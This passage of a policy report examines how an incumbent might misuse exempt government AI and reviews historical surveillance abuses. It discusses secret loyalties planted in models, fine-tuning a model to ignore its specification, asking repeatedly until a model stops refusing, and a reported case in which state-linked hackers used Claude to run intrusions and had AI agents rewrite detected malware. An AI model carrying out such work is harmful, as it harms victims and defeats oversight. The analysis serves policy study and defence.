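The concern about exclusive access applies most directly to an elected incumbent with an exempt system, because the exemption makes that access exclusive by law. Forethought recommends giving the public access to AI's strategic abilities where possible, and otherwise giving it to auditors, legislators from all the main parties and other independent groups. A ban that exempts only the executive would instead reserve those abilities for the executive.

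To secure singular loyalty, the incumbent would also have to install the system in the tax office or the justice ministry and have it rank his orders above other rules. Davidson and his co-authors do not expect this by default, since government AI will face pressure to follow the law. But they think a determined leader might succeed, especially in an emergency, when there is less scrutiny. He could also present the change as a way to make government more efficient.

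Secret loyalty is the least useful of the three to an incumbent, who can give orders openly. Forethought considers company executives the most likely people to plant one in an AI system. But if the government builds its own system, senior officials are in the same position. A defeated incumbent could then leave his successor with a civil service that still worked for the old party.

Most of the analysis concerns coups, and it assumes AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. But an incumbent could benefit from AI without a coup or military robots. Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would make selective enforcement against opponents easier, and that loyal AI could replace employees who might object. It is particularly worried about bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

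A leader could also replace officials with loyalists, as many have done, but people who are loyal, competent and willing to break the rules are scarce, and a new commissioner may refuse, as Walters did. AI would remove that scarcity if its makers could control it reliably. The evidence for this claim is much weaker than the evidence that leaders depend on officials. Forethought supports it with technical argument and invented scenarios, since no government has yet replaced a large part of its staff with AI.

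### How many people have to keep quiet

The fewer people an abuse needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse or leak. Suppose it needs *n* people, and each independently refuses or leaks with a probability of 1%. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^*n*, which is about 37% for 100 people and about 95% for five. An incumbent who used AI to replace 95 of the 100 would go from probably being exposed or blocked to probably succeeding.

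The figure of 1% is only an illustration. The table gives the chance that nobody refuses or leaks at other rates.

| Chance that each person refuses or leaks | 5 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 95% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 77% | 0.6% | almost 0 |

Cutting the number of officials involved from 100 to five makes a large difference if one in 20 would refuse, but little difference if only one in 1,000 would.

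The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, and real officials do not. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989. If each had a 1% chance of refusing or leaking, independently of the others, at least one almost certainly would have, yet the organisation operated for decades. It recruited people for their loyalty, and they all faced the same punishments. The calculation also treats a single refusal or leak as decisive, but a few defectors did not stop the Stasi.

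The calculation can account for shared loyalty. Suppose that nobody refuses in half of all departments, and that each person in the other half has a 2% chance of refusing. The average is still 1%, but the chance that all 100 people in a randomly chosen department go along rises from 37% to about 57%. For five people, it remains about 95%. Large staffs therefore protect the public less than the simple formula predicts, and replacing them with AI removes less protection.

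Officials also affect one another after somebody refuses. Comey's threat to resign was stronger because Mueller and others were ready to leave with him, but the formula treats one resignation the same as a dozen. It also assumes that all participants understand what they are taking part in. A tax official who receives one donor's file may not suspect anything, but a colleague who sees 40 such files might.

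Extra copies of an AI would not add protection the way extra people can. Copies of one model have the same training, so if one would carry out an unlawful order, the others probably would too.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Identical copies could also be an advantage if the model they share refuses to break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should require this of AI in sensitive government work. Law-following AI would work loyally for its user, but only within the law. The paper contrasts it with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for their user whenever the benefit outweighed the risk of getting caught.

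Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) defines law-following AI as AI designed to refuse both illegal orders and illegal means. Such a system would not hack an editor's phone on request, or do so on its own initiative to carry out a lawful instruction, such as finding the source of a leak.

The case for the proposal begins with the reasons human officials obey the law. Some have principles, and many fear prison or a lawsuit. A Lawfare article quotes Goldsmith, the lawyer who objected in 2004, as calling the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check". The article applies this to a hypothetical from a Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders commandos to assassinate a rival. Soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but nobody can meaningfully punish an AI.

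O'Keefe and colleagues give a less dramatic example, in which a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may have no remedy, because the AI is not a "person" whom the prisoner can sue, the state may be immune, and the staff who withheld the medicine believed the note.

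They therefore want an agency to show that its AI follows the law, by having it reach a minimum score on a test, before putting it to work. This would resemble the rules that already keep people with certain criminal convictions out of the FBI and the armed forces. Congress could also allow lawsuits against the government over harm done by AI henchmen.

An alternative is to forbid governments to use such AI, which would mean removing the exemption. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position but are sceptical, because citizens would lose better public services, foreign rivals might not hold back, and officials may need AI to supervise other AI. These reasons, some of which politicians also give for an exemption, are much weaker for a tax office than for an army.

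Law-following AI, if it worked, could be more reliable than human officials. It would have no career to protect, and every copy would refuse an illegal order. Nixon found a willing official on his third attempt, but a president whose departments all ran the same law-following model might not find one.

### Who writes the rules and who can change them

Developers usually describe how a model should behave in a document called a model specification and train the model to follow it. Whoever writes the specification can decide what the model does when the president's orders conflict with the law. Forethought notes that a company's contract can limit what a government does with a model, since the government cannot rewrite the contract alone. No such contract covers an exempt system that the government builds for itself. Officials who work for the incumbent would write the specification and could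 amend it.

They could also change the model directly. Technical staff routinely fine-tune models, and fine-tuning can produce a version that ignores the original specification. Forethought suggests recording a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several safe places, so that inspectors can check whether anyone has altered the model. It also recommends access controls that bind even the most senior insiders, including approval by several people. Without such controls, an incumbent could replace a model that refused with one that obeyed, much as Nixon replaced Richardson and Ruckelshaus, but without resignations to alert the public.

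Even a model that nobody had tampered with would need a way to decide what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting it rely on its own legal reasoning, but that could lead it to eccentric conclusions. They find it more appealing to have the model predict what a court would decide, as long as it doesn't count on bribing a judge or obtaining a pardon. But many rules that bind the executive almost never reach a court, which leaves little to base a prediction on.

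The NSA programme was in that position for years. If an AI had followed the Office of Legal Counsel, it would have accepted the programme in 2001 and rejected part of it in 2004, when the office had a new head. The president chooses the head of that office. An AI that defers to the executive's lawyers will be only as independent as they are, so an incumbent could make it more obedient by appointing compliant lawyers.

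Forethought considers other ways to settle unclear cases and finds problems with each. An AI that follows the intentions of the people who wrote its specification gives them too much power, because nobody else can see what they intended. An AI that defers completely to a committee would let the committee seize power. An AI that relies on the text alone may exploit loopholes. Forethought recommends testing models on a very large number of difficult cases before using them. This would catch many mistakes, but it would not settle whose interpretation should prevail in a real constitutional dispute.

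### Orders that are lawful but abusive

A larger problem with law-following AI is that it may carry out an abusive order that is legal. Walters understood that auditing McGovern's donors was wrong without a statute forbidding it, and he warned Dean about the scandal it would cause. Congress did not make it a crime until 1998 for the president, the vice president or their staff to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. In 1972, an AI in Walters's post that refused only clearly illegal orders might have carried out the audits.

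The 1998 law would help if the order named its targets. But an incumbent could have the tax agency examine everyone who gave to certain kinds of non-profit, or everyone with some feature common among opposition donors. The rule would look neutral and the errors in the returns would be real, so the AI might carry out thousands of lawful audits without any sign of the motive. The law also requires IRS officers and employees who receive a forbidden request to report it to an inspector general. An AI is probably neither, so Congress would have to extend that duty to cover it.

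O'Keefe and colleagues accept that many immoral acts are legal. They would still rather align AI with the law than with its developers' moral views, because elected legislatures make laws and courts settle disputes about them. This argument is strong when the user is an elected government. Voters give a government the right to have its lawful policies carried out, and an AI that refused lawful orders on moral grounds would transfer some of that right to whoever trained it.

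But legislators wrote these laws with human limits in mind. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), rules written for people may be inadequate for acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI. For example, legislators could tolerate a complicated tax code partly because no agency could check every return.

Forethought proposes that government AI should serve the official purpose of the institution that uses it, not the political interests of a person or party. This standard falls between law and general morality, and it would prohibit the donor audits without affecting ordinary policy. Legislators could get much the same result by making it a crime to use an exempt system against lawful political activity, since a law-following AI would then have to refuse.

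Either rule would still depend on what the AI knows. Officials could give it false information or divide the work so that no single session revealed the pattern. Forethought accepts that some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions and recommends that people review the logs afterwards.

### What current models refuse

According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, Claude declined some harmful requests and carried out others, and the company's safeguards worked unevenly. For example, Claude initially refused the police academy student who chose citizens for "control", but the student still succeeded.

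Claude also did work that was plainly illegal where the victims lived. Anthropic describes a group whose methods and targets match Russian state espionage. The group used Claude to run commands on victims' computers, collect passwords and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The human operators stepped in mostly to adjust the instructions. Anthropic trained Claude and forbids hacking, but a group probably working for a state still got Claude to hack.

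Anthropic found no such operations on its newer Fable and Mythos models, so better safeguards may help. Its report can't be used to estimate how often any model refuses, because Anthropic selected notable cases in which somebody misused Claude. A government with its own system could also remove the safeguards that these users had to get around.

A high refusal rate may protect less than it seems to, because an official can ask again. Suppose a model refuses an unlawful request 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it refuses 100 attempts in a row is 0.99^100, the same 37% as before. This time the odds favor the incumbent, who has a 63% chance of getting what he wants at least once. When Dean asked Walters again two weeks after their first meeting, Walters knew exactly what Dean was asking for. But a new session with a model may have no record of earlier refusals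 unless somebody has set it up to keep one.

### Why the change might be smaller

The simplest reason to doubt that AI would change much is that officials often obey. NSA staff ran a legally doubtful programme for years, and Bork dismissed Cox within hours. If officials nearly always obey, a leader gains little by replacing them. But even a small risk of refusal can deter him, particularly when exposure could cost him his office. The man Dean asked refused, and later gave the list to Congress.

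AI might also make abuse easier to prove. Dean could hand over a list in a private meeting, whereas an instruction to an AI system normally leaves a written record. Forethought recommends keeping logs and having the AI alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. A record can matter even when the leader holds it. Nixon's own recordings helped end his presidency, though that depended on his failing to destroy them and obeying a court order to hand them over. An incumbent who controls an exempt system could switch off the logs or classify them as secret.

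Leaders may also distrust AI. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI will do what its user intends. A ruler who replaced his guards with machines would have to worry that a programmer or a foreign spy had secretly made them obey someone else, or that they would refuse orders when he needed them. He could not judge a model as he judges generals he has known for years, and the experts who could test it for him might be disloyal themselves.

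This is a good reason to expect leaders to be slow in handing their armies over to AI, but it applies much less to paperwork. An incumbent can let an AI read tax returns without trusting it with his life, and one loyal assistant can check a few dozen audit letters before they go out. Distrust of AI is therefore more likely to keep soldiers in their posts than to keep tax officials in theirs.

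## What elected governments have done with surveillance powers

Walters kept Nixon's list in his safe, but other federal agencies had been spying on lawful opponents for decades. Most of what the public knows about that spying comes from the Church Committee, a Senate committee of six Democrats and five Republicans that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976 under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. Its members and staff could read the agencies' files and question officials under oath, so their reports are stronger evidence than a newspaper leak or a company's account of its customers.

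### The FBI's secret campaigns

J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, started COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program") in 1956, under the Republican president Dwight Eisenhower. He continued it under the Democrats John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson and closed it in 1971, under Nixon. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) sorts the targets into five groups: the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacists such as the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalists, and the students and antiwar activists of the New Left. FBI headquarters approved more than 2,300 actions against them.

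Many of these actions had nothing to do with gathering information. FBI agents tried to break up marriages, get people fired and start gang wars between violent rivals, according to another Church Committee volume, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*. No statute authorised this. The committee thought the FBI began punishing people this way partly out of frustration with Supreme Court rulings that limited prosecution and other open action against dissidents.

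The FBI's best-known target was the civil rights leader Martin Luther King. In October 1963 the attorney general, Robert Kennedy, let the FBI tap King's phones after Hoover warned that one of King's advisers was a communist. Agents also hid microphones in his hotel rooms. In November 1964, a few weeks before King received the Nobel Peace Prize, the FBI mailed him a recording from those rooms and an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. The campaign lasted until his murder in 1968. The Church Committee found that it "violated the law and fundamental human decency".

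The FBI's surveillance of Martin Luther King Jr. began with a security question that the attorney general thought worth answering. But the FBI mostly collected material about King's private life, and it used that material against him.

COINTELPRO came to light because a group of activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and mailed the files they stole to newspapers. Hoover closed the programme the following month.

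### Files at the CIA, the Army and the tax agency

The 1947 law that created the CIA denies it police powers and any internal security role. But in August 1967 its director, Richard Helms, set up a group to look for foreign money or direction behind the antiwar movement, a subject that preoccupied President Johnson. The operation, later called CHAOS, grew under Nixon and ended in 1974. The CIA told both presidents that it had found no significant foreign control, and both asked it to keep looking.

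Official counts of the CHAOS files differ. The Church Committee reported some 10,000 files on American citizens and groups. The Rockefeller Commission, which President Gerald Ford appointed in 1975 under his vice president, counted about 13,000 files, 7,200 of them on American citizens. Both reported about 300,000 indexed names. The CIA group had at most 52 staff, according to the commission. That was about one for every 5,800 names, so the group could have learned little about most of the people in its index. It still sent 3,000 memoranda to the FBI. The reporter Seymour Hersh exposed the operation in the New York Times in December 1974.

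The Army had files on about 100,000 Americans and a similar number of organisations. The Church Committee names both the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and the far-right John Birch Society among the organisations. Between 1969 and 1973, a special staff at the IRS opened files on more than 11,000 people and groups, and started some tax investigations for political reasons. The Church Committee also found that the CIA and the FBI illegally opened mail under twelve programmes between 1940 and 1973.

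### Telegrams and watch lists at the NSA

The longest-running programme started as foreign intelligence. In August 1945 Army officers asked three telegraph companies for copies of foreign governments' telegrams. Lawyers told the companies that this would be illegal in peacetime, according to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*. The companies agreed anyway, on condition that the attorney general protect them from lawsuits. In 1947 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, told them that President Harry Truman, a Democrat, and his attorney general approved. They received the same assurance in 1949, and the committee found no sign that they sought it again.

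The NSA inherited this operation, code-named SHAMROCK, and ran it until May 1975 under presidents of both parties. Two of the companies gave the agency access to virtually all the international telegrams Americans sent through them. In the later years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month. The Church Committee noted that the NSA never told the companies it was reading Americans' telegrams, and that the companies apparently didn't ask whether it was.

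The NSA searched the telegrams and other communications it intercepted for names on watch lists. In October 1967, during Johnson's presidency, the head of Army intelligence, General William Yarborough, asked the NSA whether foreign governments were influencing American "peace" and "Black Power" groups. The NSA's director told him the next day that the agency was putting more effort into the subject. A senior NSA official later called Yarborough's request unprecedented.

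From 1967 to 1973, about 1,200 American names went on the civil disturbance list, about 950 of them from the FBI and about 180 from the Secret Service. The watch lists led to roughly 2,000 reports, one in ten of which came from messages between two Americans. The Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the dissidents or control over them.

In July 1969, during Nixon's first year in office, the NSA put the watch lists under a formal charter called MINARET. It covered Americans whose activities "may result in civil disturbances", whether or not they had a foreign connection. Staff had to keep the agency's name off the reports and leave them out of the normal filing system. The NSA also asked some recipients to destroy the reports or return them within two weeks, a precaution it did not take even with its most sensitive foreign intelligence. Because most of the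 messages were personal and harmless, the committee concluded that the NSA imposed this secrecy because the targets were American.

MINARET ended because of a criminal case. In 1973 Henry Petersen, a senior Justice Department official, asked the intelligence agencies whether they had spied on the defendants in a prosecution, and so learned of the watch lists. Richardson, the attorney general, told the NSA on 1 October that the legality of the lists was questionable. The NSA stopped using them against Americans, but the public heard about them only in 1975. A declassified NSA history later named some of the people on the lists, including King, the boxer Muhammad Ali, and Senators Frank Church and Howard Baker, a Republican on Church's committee.

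### What presidents asked for

Agency heads set up these programmes, and the files rarely contain a direct presidential order. Yarborough testified that he knew of no order from Johnson, though Johnson was deeply interested in the unrest. The agencies may have acted alone, or presidents may have made their wishes known without writing them down.

Presidents did ask for political information in other cases the Church Committee documented. Franklin Roosevelt had the FBI record the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defence policy. Johnson had it check the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in 1964. At that year's Democratic convention, FBI agents sent Johnson's aides reports on rival delegates, based partly on wiretaps. Nixon approved wiretaps to find leaks, and his White House received political gossip from them. The committee concluded unanimously that the problems were "not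 the product of any single administration, party, or man".

The committee had good grounds for this. Each of the long programmes continued through at least one change in the president's party. A new president therefore inherited a working programme against people who, in some cases, opposed him too.

### FBI searches of foreign intelligence data

Section 702, which Congress added to the surveillance laws in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The government may not target Americans, but it collects their messages when they write to a foreign target. The FBI can then search its share of the data for an American's name, email address or phone number. Before 2024, the rules required a search to be reasonably likely to turn up foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

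FBI staff broke this rule 278,000 times, according to Fox News' *FBI improperly used warrantless search powers 278,000 times*. Judge Rudolph Contreras of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that supervises the programme, described the violations in an April 2022 opinion that the government published a year later. FBI staff looked up 133 people arrested in connection with the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and thousands of people in connection with the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023) reports that nobody opened any raw communications in the largest set of searches related to the Capitol attack.

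The search closest to this report's subject covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. An FBI analyst searched for all of them at once, saying the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence to meet the standard. The government has not named the candidate, who lost.

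The FBI also improperly searched for information on elected officials. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman from Illinois, said in 2023 that he was the member of Congress whose name FBI staff had wrongly searched several times. The court's next opinion, from April 2023, described improper searches in 2022 for a US senator, a state senator and a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief. The Record reports that the FBI notified the US senator but not the other two. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns against these searches, says the FBI also searched for journalists, political commentators and a congressional chief of staff.

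None of the published opinions describes an order from a president or a party. FBI staff seem to have misunderstood the rule or ignored it because searching was easy, and the people they searched for included both left-wing protesters and Trump supporters. This is very different from COINTELPRO, but protection against a political search still depended on how one analyst read the rule.

The software also made broad searches too easy. A batch job lets FBI staff run many searches at once with one shared justification, so one sentence about foreign influence could justify searches for 19,000 people. FBI systems used to include Section 702 data in a search unless the user excluded it. In 2021 and 2022 the bureau reversed this default and required a lawyer's approval for large batches.

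Searches for Americans then fell from nearly 3.4 million in the year to November 2021 to about 204,000 in the next. The new software does not account for the whole drop, because more than half of the earlier searches were for possible victims of one foreign hacking campaign. Even without those searches, the drop was well over 80%.

### Compliance after the reforms

The court estimated in its 2023 opinion that about 1.8% of FBI searches still broke the rule, according to ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications*. In April 2024 Congress wrote several of the FBI's new practices into law and added others. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) lists the main changes:

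- FBI staff must write down a reason and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before searching for an American.
- They may no longer search only for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions.
- The Justice Department must audit every search for an American within 180 days.
- If a search uses a member of Congress's name, the FBI must generally tell that member and the congressional leadership.

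The FBI searched for 57,094 terms linked to Americans in the year to November 2023 and 5,518 in the year after, according to a newer method that counts each term once. The figure rose by about a third in 2025, to 7,413, which ODNI calls a slight increase. The count overstates searches in one respect, because the FBI counts a whole batch of terms if any one of them concerns an American.

The government put compliance at 98.9% in ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). If that rate applied to all 7,413 search terms, about 80 would have broken the rules. That would be a large improvement on the figures in the 2022 opinion, but 80 searches could still cover every candidate in several close elections. A mistyped email address also counts the same in this rate as an improper search for a senator.

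The figures are also incomplete. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned that FBI staff were using an "advanced filter function" to look through foreign targets' communications. Just Security's *Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* reports that the bureau neither logged nor audited these searches for Americans, although the law required both, and argues that the true totals and compliance rate for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown. Recorded searches have clearly fallen, but it is not known how many searches were made with the unlogged filter instead.

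The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) examined the new rules and found far fewer violations. But the review covered only one year, and the inspector general could not say the problem was over, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025).

### Spyware in four European democracies

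Spyware gives an agency access to more information than a wiretap does. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over a phone, copies its messages (including encrypted ones) and can switch on its microphone. NSO says it sells only to governments. In 2021 and 2022, researchers found Pegasus or a rival product, Predator, on the phones of politicians and journalists in Poland, Hungary, Spain and Greece.

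Poland's use of spyware is the case most clearly connected to an election. In 2017 the Law and Justice government used 25 million zlotys from a fund for crime victims to buy the spyware Pegasus for its anti-corruption bureau. In December 2021 Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto that examines phones for spyware, identified the first Polish victims. One was Krzysztof Brejza, who had run the main opposition party's campaign in the 2019 parliamentary election. Someone had hacked his phone 33 times that year, and state television broadcast doctored versions of his text messages during the campaign.

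Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of Poland's Law and Justice party, admitted that Poland had the Pegasus spyware but denied using it against the opposition. After the party lost power in 2023, the new prosecutor general reported that the security services had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. That number includes suspects in ordinary criminal cases, so it is not a count of political targets. Courts had approved the surveillance, but according to testimony at Polish inquiries, the judges did not know which tool they were approving. Prosecutors have charged a former deputy justice minister over the purchase. They also want to try the former justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, who received asylum in Hungary in January 2026. Both men deny wrongdoing.

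In Hungary, the surveillance may have been legal under national law. In 2021, a group of newspapers obtained a leaked list of phone numbers, about 300 of them Hungarian. Being on the list does not prove that a phone was hacked, but tests found Pegasus spyware on the phones of several people, including the investigative journalists Szabolcs Panyi and András Szabó. A senior member of the ruling party, Fidesz, confirmed that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus. The data protection authority found no breach of the law, and prosecutors closed their investigation in 2022.

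Hungarian law let the justice minister, not a judge, approve surveillance for national security. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 2016 that this system violated the right to privacy, but the government kept it. Because a member of the government could make surveillance legal by approving it, the official finding that the surveillance was legal is weak evidence that it was justified.

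Citizen Lab reported in April 2022 that someone had used spyware against at least 65 people connected to the Catalan independence movement, mostly between 2017 and 2020, when Spain had first a conservative and then a socialist government. The head of Spain's intelligence service, Paz Esteban, told a closed parliamentary committee that her agency had spied on 18 people with a judge's approval. They included Pere Aragonès, who later became Catalonia's president. Spain's ombudsman reviewed those 18 cases and found them lawful. No authority has explained who spied on the others.

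The Spanish government had a stronger case for watching some separatists than Poland had for watching Brejza, because it could point to an illegal referendum in 2017 and violent protests in 2019. It is much harder to justify surveillance of lawyers and elected legislators who had nothing to do with violence. The government dismissed Esteban in May 2022, after someone had also hacked the prime minister's phone. Catalan targets have gone to court, but nobody had been convicted by early 2026.

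In Greece, officials admitted to wiretapping an opposition politician but not to targeting him with spyware. In 2021 the intelligence service, which reported to Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis, tapped Nikos Androulakis's phone while he was running to lead his party. Around the same time, someone sent him a link that would have installed the spyware Predator. The European Parliament's technical staff found the link in 2022. Mitsotakis called the wiretap legal but wrong, and said he had not known of it. The head of the intelligence service resigned, as did Mitsotakis's chief aide, who was also his nephew.

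The Greek data protection authority identified 87 people targeted with Predator spyware, including journalists, military officers and government ministers. The intelligence service had also tapped the phones of 27 of them. Critics say the overlap shows that one office ran both operations. But in 2024 a Supreme Court prosecutor concluded that no state agency had used Predator. No official has been convicted, though in February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people linked to the companies behind the spyware and suspended their sentences while they appealed.

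The European Parliament held an inquiry into spyware in 2022 and 2023, though its members had no power to punish anyone. It concluded that the Polish government had used Pegasus as part of a system for watching its critics and staying in power, and that the Hungarian government had used it to attack media freedom. In Greece, it found that spyware had been used occasionally for political and financial gain, but not as part of a system like Poland's.

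Voters did not reliably punish these governments either. Fidesz won a two-thirds majority nine months after the Hungarian revelations, and Mitsotakis won again in 2023. The Polish government lost that year, but surveillance was only one of many issues in the election. These results fit the earlier point that a backlash is less likely when a government leaves most voters alone.

### Disputed American cases since 2023

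The Department of Homeland Security has used administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval, to find out who runs anonymous social media accounts. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the department had sent hundreds to Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord over several months. The department sought the names and contact details behind accounts that criticised Immigration and Customs Enforcement or posted its agents' locations. Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of the subpoenas.

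The department says it has broad legal authority and needs the information to keep its officers safe. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represents some of the account holders, says the department is trying to frighten people out of lawful criticism and is relying on a law about customs investigations. Either could be right about a particular account, since some people do threaten officers. But when account holders have gone to court, as in a case about a community-watch account in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, the department has withdrawn its subpoenas before a judge could rule. This protects the account holders who sue, but without a ruling the department can still try again with people who don't.

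Republicans make a similar charge against the Biden administration. In 2023 prosecutors under the special counsel Jack Smith obtained phone records of nine Republican members of Congress for the days around the Capitol attack. The records showed whom the members had called, but not what they said. Court orders barred the phone companies from telling the members, who learned of it in October 2025 from Senator Chuck Grassley. He and his colleagues call the collection of these records spying on political opponents. Smith says that the subpoenas were lawful and a normal step in investigating the attempt to overturn the 2020 election. The narrow dates and the link to a real criminal investigation support him, but the administration was investigating its main rival.

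A dispute in 2025 resembles the selective audits described earlier. Bill Pulte, whom Trump had appointed to regulate the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, accused several people of lying on mortgage applications and referred them to the Justice Department. They included Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had sued Trump for fraud, and Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator. Pulte said nobody is above the law. Critics said he was checking Trump's opponents and ignoring his allies, and the news organisation ProPublica found that several members of Trump's cabinet had similar mortgages.

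A grand jury indicted James in October 2025. A judge threw out the case the next month because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful, and two more grand juries then declined to indict her. James and Schiff deny the accusations. Neither the judge nor the grand juries decided whether Pulte had chosen his targets for political reasons.

### Comparing the cases

The table counts the years until disclosure from the start of the activity to the first substantial public report of it.

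| Case | Power used | Legal basis | Targets | How it came to light | Years until disclosure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO, US, 1956–71 | Informers, wiretaps, harassment | Director's orders; no statute | Five groups; over 2,300 actions | Burglary | 15 | Closed; new FBI guidelines |
| CHAOS, US, 1967–74 | Secret files, agents | Director's orders, despite the 1947 law | Files on about 7,200 citizens | Newspaper report | 7 | Closed; official inquiries |
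| MINARET, US, 1967–73 | Interception by name | Executive directives | About 1,200 American names | Senate inquiry | 8 | Closed; 1978 law |
| SHAMROCK, US, 1945–75 | Copies of telegrams | Officials' assurances | Millions of telegrams | Press and Senate inquiry | 30 | Closed; 1978 law |
| Section 702 searches, US, 2020–22 | Searches of intercepted messages | Section 702, misapplied | Protesters, 19,000 donors, a senator | Published court opinions | 1–3 | New limits in 2024 |
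| Pegasus, Poland, 2017–22 | Spyware | Court approval | 578 people, not all political | Phone tests | 4 | Former officials charged |
| Pegasus, Hungary, from 2018 | Spyware | Minister's approval | About 300 numbers listed, fewer confirmed | Leaked list, phone tests | 3 | Authorities found no breach |
| Pegasus, Spain, 2017–20 | Spyware | Judge's approval for 18 people | At least 65 people | Phone tests | 3–5 | Agency head dismissed |
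| Predator and wiretaps, Greece, 2020–22 | Spyware, wiretaps | Prosecutor's approval for wiretaps only | 87 people | Phone tests | 1–2 | Two resignations; four private convictions under appeal |
| Lawmakers' phone records, US, 2023 | Subpoenas | Criminal investigation | Nine Republicans | Senator's disclosure | 2 | Disputed |
| Mortgage referrals, US, 2025 | Access to loan files | Regulator's powers | At least four officials | Announced openly | 0 | One indictment, dismissed |
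| Subpoenas over immigration critics, US, 2025–26 | Administrative subpoenas | Customs law, disputed | Hundreds of subpoenas | Notices to users | Under 1 | Some withdrawn in court |

The newer cases came to light much sooner. Part of this difference is probably real, because phones keep traces that a laboratory can find, companies often notify their users, and the surveillance court now publishes opinions. But the comparison is biased, because it leaves out recent programmes that are still secret. A programme started in 2017 and hidden for as long as SHAMROCK would become public in 2047.

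Luck also played a large part in the older discoveries. If the burglars had chosen another office, or Petersen had not asked about one set of defendants, COINTELPRO and MINARET might have continued for years. Even the Senate's investigation of the NSA depended on very few people. In *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, Snider (1999) recalls that he was 30 and new to foreign intelligence when he and one colleague got the assignment.

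### Why no rate of abuse follows

A list like this cannot give the probability that an incumbent will misuse an exempt system, because nobody knows how many governments had such powers and did not misuse them, or how many misused them without anyone finding out. NSO told the European Parliament's inquiry that it had sold Pegasus to 14 EU countries, and three of them appear in the table. The other 11 may have used it only against criminals and spies, or they may have misused it against people whose phones were never tested.

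The record also overrepresents abuse, because scandals attract more attention than a wiretap that caught a terrorist and then ended on time. The 578 Polish cases, and the foreign names that made up most of the NSA's watch lists, include a lot of surveillance that few people would object to. The United States, Poland and Greece all used surveillance against lawful opponents while holding competitive elections, so elections alone do not prevent it. But the record cannot show that most governments with the power would do the same.

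Some reforms have worked. At its peak in early 1973, the NSA's watch list had 600 American names that no judge had reviewed. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which generally requires the government to persuade a special court before it wiretaps anyone inside the country for foreign intelligence. ODNI estimates that the government targeted 49 Americans in 2025 under orders that require probable cause. That January, the court refused an FBI application that did not meet that standard. These figures exclude Section 702 searches and commercial data, so they do not measure all surveillance of Americans, but they show that a legal limit can hold for decades in the area it covers.

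The limit was weakest where officials could avoid the court. Bush's programme did so after 2001, and buying data from brokers requires no court order. But the Section 702 abuses came to light because the 2008 law gave judges and Justice Department lawyers a reason to look. The reforms of the 1970s made it possible to find, count and reduce those abuses, though they did not prevent them.

Reform has been much more common than punishment. No American official went to prison for any of the four Cold War programmes. In 1980 a jury convicted two former FBI leaders, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, of approving illegal break-ins at the homes of radicals' friends and relatives in the early 1970s. President Ronald Reagan pardoned both the following year, saying they had acted in good faith to protect the country.

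## Whether a state or a company is the safer custodian

A state can pardon its own officials when they break the law, as President Reagan did with Felt and Miller. A company cannot pardon its employees. If they broke into people's homes, the police could arrest them without asking the chief executive. But voters can remove a president, and they have no say over who runs a company. The table compares a democratic government with a large AI company as custodians of general AI.

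| Criterion | State | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Power to coerce | Can search, fine, arrest and imprison people | Can dismiss staff, cut off customers and sue |
| Removal | By voters, and in some countries by the legislature | By the board or shareholders, unless a founder controls the votes |
| Legal limits | Constitution, human rights law and statutes, with exceptions for national security | Criminal, privacy and consumer law, but few constitutional duties |
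| Openness to inspection | Legislators, courts, auditors and the press, except for secret material | Regulators, courts and investors, except for many trade secrets |
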